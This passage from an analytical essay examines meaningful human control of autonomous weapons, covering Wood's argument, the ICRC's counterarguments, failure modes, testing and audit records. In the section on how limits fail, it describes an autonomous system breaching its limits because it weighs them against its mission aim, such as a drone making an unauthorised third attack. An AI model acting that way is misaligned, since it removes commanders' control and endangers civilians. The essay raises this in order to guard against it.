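Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. Wood compares a commander whose weapon hits a bulldozer anyway to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier knows that civilians might be inside, and controls the grenade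 but not everything that follows.

A weapon used this way carries out its user's intentions. Wood contrasts it with decision-support software, which can lead officers to rely on its output instead of their own judgment, even though they still authorize the attack. On this view, an officer who spends 20 seconds approving each name from Lavender may have less control than one who spends an hour planning where an unsupervised drone may search for and attack targets.

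Wood assumes competent users who act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that learn in the field. He doesn't claim to make a general case for autonomous weapons. But his idea of control requires little. He says that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of it and is using it criminally. A reckless launch could therefore count as controlled, and other rules would have to forbid it. Campaigners chose the word "meaningful" because they wanted the standard itself to require more.

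Their best reply is that a grenade explodes within seconds, in a building the soldier can see, while a drone may strike 40 minutes after launch, when the reason for the attack no longer applies. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. The bus was a lawful target when the commander approved it, and it still looks the same. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Without a link to the drone, nobody can do that, even if someone at headquarters learns that the bus is carrying civilians again.

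Philosophers make a broader version of this objection. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) summarises the worry that an unsupervised weapon can't adapt when those circumstances change. Wood replies that no law requires a weapon to follow reasons, because people do the reasoning. He accepts that they must take more precautions as the distance and delay grow.

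But whatever precautions people take at launch, they can't know what the bus will be doing 40 minutes later. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank is much less likely than a bus to become a civilian object during the flight. The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier can surrender in seconds, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons wouldn't risk hitting someone who is wounded or surrendering.

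Wood's argument is convincing for a short hunt for tanks where there are no civilians, which the ICRC's proposed restrictions would allow. It is weak when the targets are buses and weaker still when they are people. The Geneva group's earlier drafts restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, but the ICRC reports that the 2026 draft dropped this restriction.

### How limits fail

Information about civilians goes out of date before the drone takes off. For example, an officer marks a cell as empty at noon, using pictures from 11:30, and a drone enters it at 14:00. By then, shelling in the next village has sent 40 cars along the road through the cell. If the drone misidentifies 1% of cars, the expected number of wrong identifications is 0.4, where the commander assumed zero. The time limit should therefore run from when the area was last observed, not from launch, just as an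 expiring authorisation should run from when the camera took the picture. Carey acknowledges that keeping the map right as the battle moves is "the real work".

Intent is harder to write down than a boundary. A lieutenant told to "keep rocket launchers off the road until dusk" knows that a launcher under repair in a barn can wait, but software needs someone to spell that out. According to Hepworth and colleagues, researchers who study shared understanding between people and robots measure it only on the human side, mostly with questionnaires. Nobody has settled on a definition of the machine's understanding or a way to measure it. A tester can establish that a vehicle obeys a 5% limit, but not that it understands why the commander set one. It would be safer to use fixed limits to rule out whatever must never happen, and to use stated intent only for choosing among the actions those limits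 allow.

Recognition software may also make more mistakes in the field than in its tests. The 1% error rate in the drone example is an average that depends on the mix of vehicles. If 10 of the 20 vehicles are tractors and the software mistakes 30% of tractors for launchers, the expected number of wrong identifications rises from 0.2 to 3.

Wood suggests combining sensors, which helps if they make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, three sensors that are each wrong 10% of the time would all be wrong in only 1 of 1,000 cases. But a bulldozer is heavy, loud and made of metal, so it may well cause the same error in all three.

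He also describes a commander who switches off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where tanks barely shake the earth and the weapon would otherwise find nothing. This adjustment is sensible, but it removes a safeguard because the safeguard was stopping attacks, and other adjustments will look just as sensible under pressure. If a commander doubles the search area and accepts a lower confidence score that doubles the error rate, the expected number of mistakes quadruples, from 0.2 to 0.8.

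The machine can also exceed its limits if its designers let it weigh them against the aim. The ambulance vehicle took its 7% detour because the aim was to save a life. Similar reasoning could lead an armed drone that had used up its two permitted attacks to attack a third launcher. Its designers need to decide beforehand that the limit on attacks takes priority over the aim.

### Tests and records

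Testers can check most of the limits by giving the weapon opportunities to break them. They cut every link and jam satellite navigation, then wait for the position estimate to drift. They place good targets just outside the boundary, reveal others a minute after the time limit, and present a third target when the drone may attack only two. For a machine that interprets orders, they can also set up a mission that it can complete only by exceeding a limit.

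If a drone passes 300 trials in a row, testers can be 95% confident that it breaks the limit less than 1% of the time under those conditions. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 successful trials in a row, many of which would have to be simulated.

The same arithmetic applies to recognition. Software that makes no mistakes on 300 civilian vehicles probably has an error rate below 1% for similar vehicles in similar weather. Because the result only covers conditions like those tested, the test should include tractors, mud, smoke and decoys. The ICRC wants states to keep the Geneva draft's call for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". Testers also have to say whether the 1% is per vehicle or per look. If the risk is 1% per look and a drone passes the same 20 parked vehicles ten times, the software will make two mistakes on average.

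Records have to show who set the limits and whether the weapon kept to them. On Carey's map, every boundary has an author, a rating, a timestamp and an expiry. After a bad strike, investigators could ask whether the officer classified the cell correctly and whether the drone's rating was justified. They would also need the software version, the date of the last pictures of the area and a list of every change to the limits and who made it. That list would make it easy to spot a unit that widened its search areas 30 times in a month and never narrowed one.

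Recording what the drone did is harder, because a single-use drone usually destroys its log when it hits something and can't send a copy without a link. An army could recover the logs of drones that found no target and came home. It could also fly one drone in 20 with a recorder instead of a warhead, over the same ground and under the same limits, and count how many civilian vehicles the software would have attacked.

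For the drones that do explode, investigators can compare the impact site with the boundary the crew loaded. A crater well outside the boundary shows that the drone did not stay within its limits. If the crater is inside, someone still has to find out what the drone hit.
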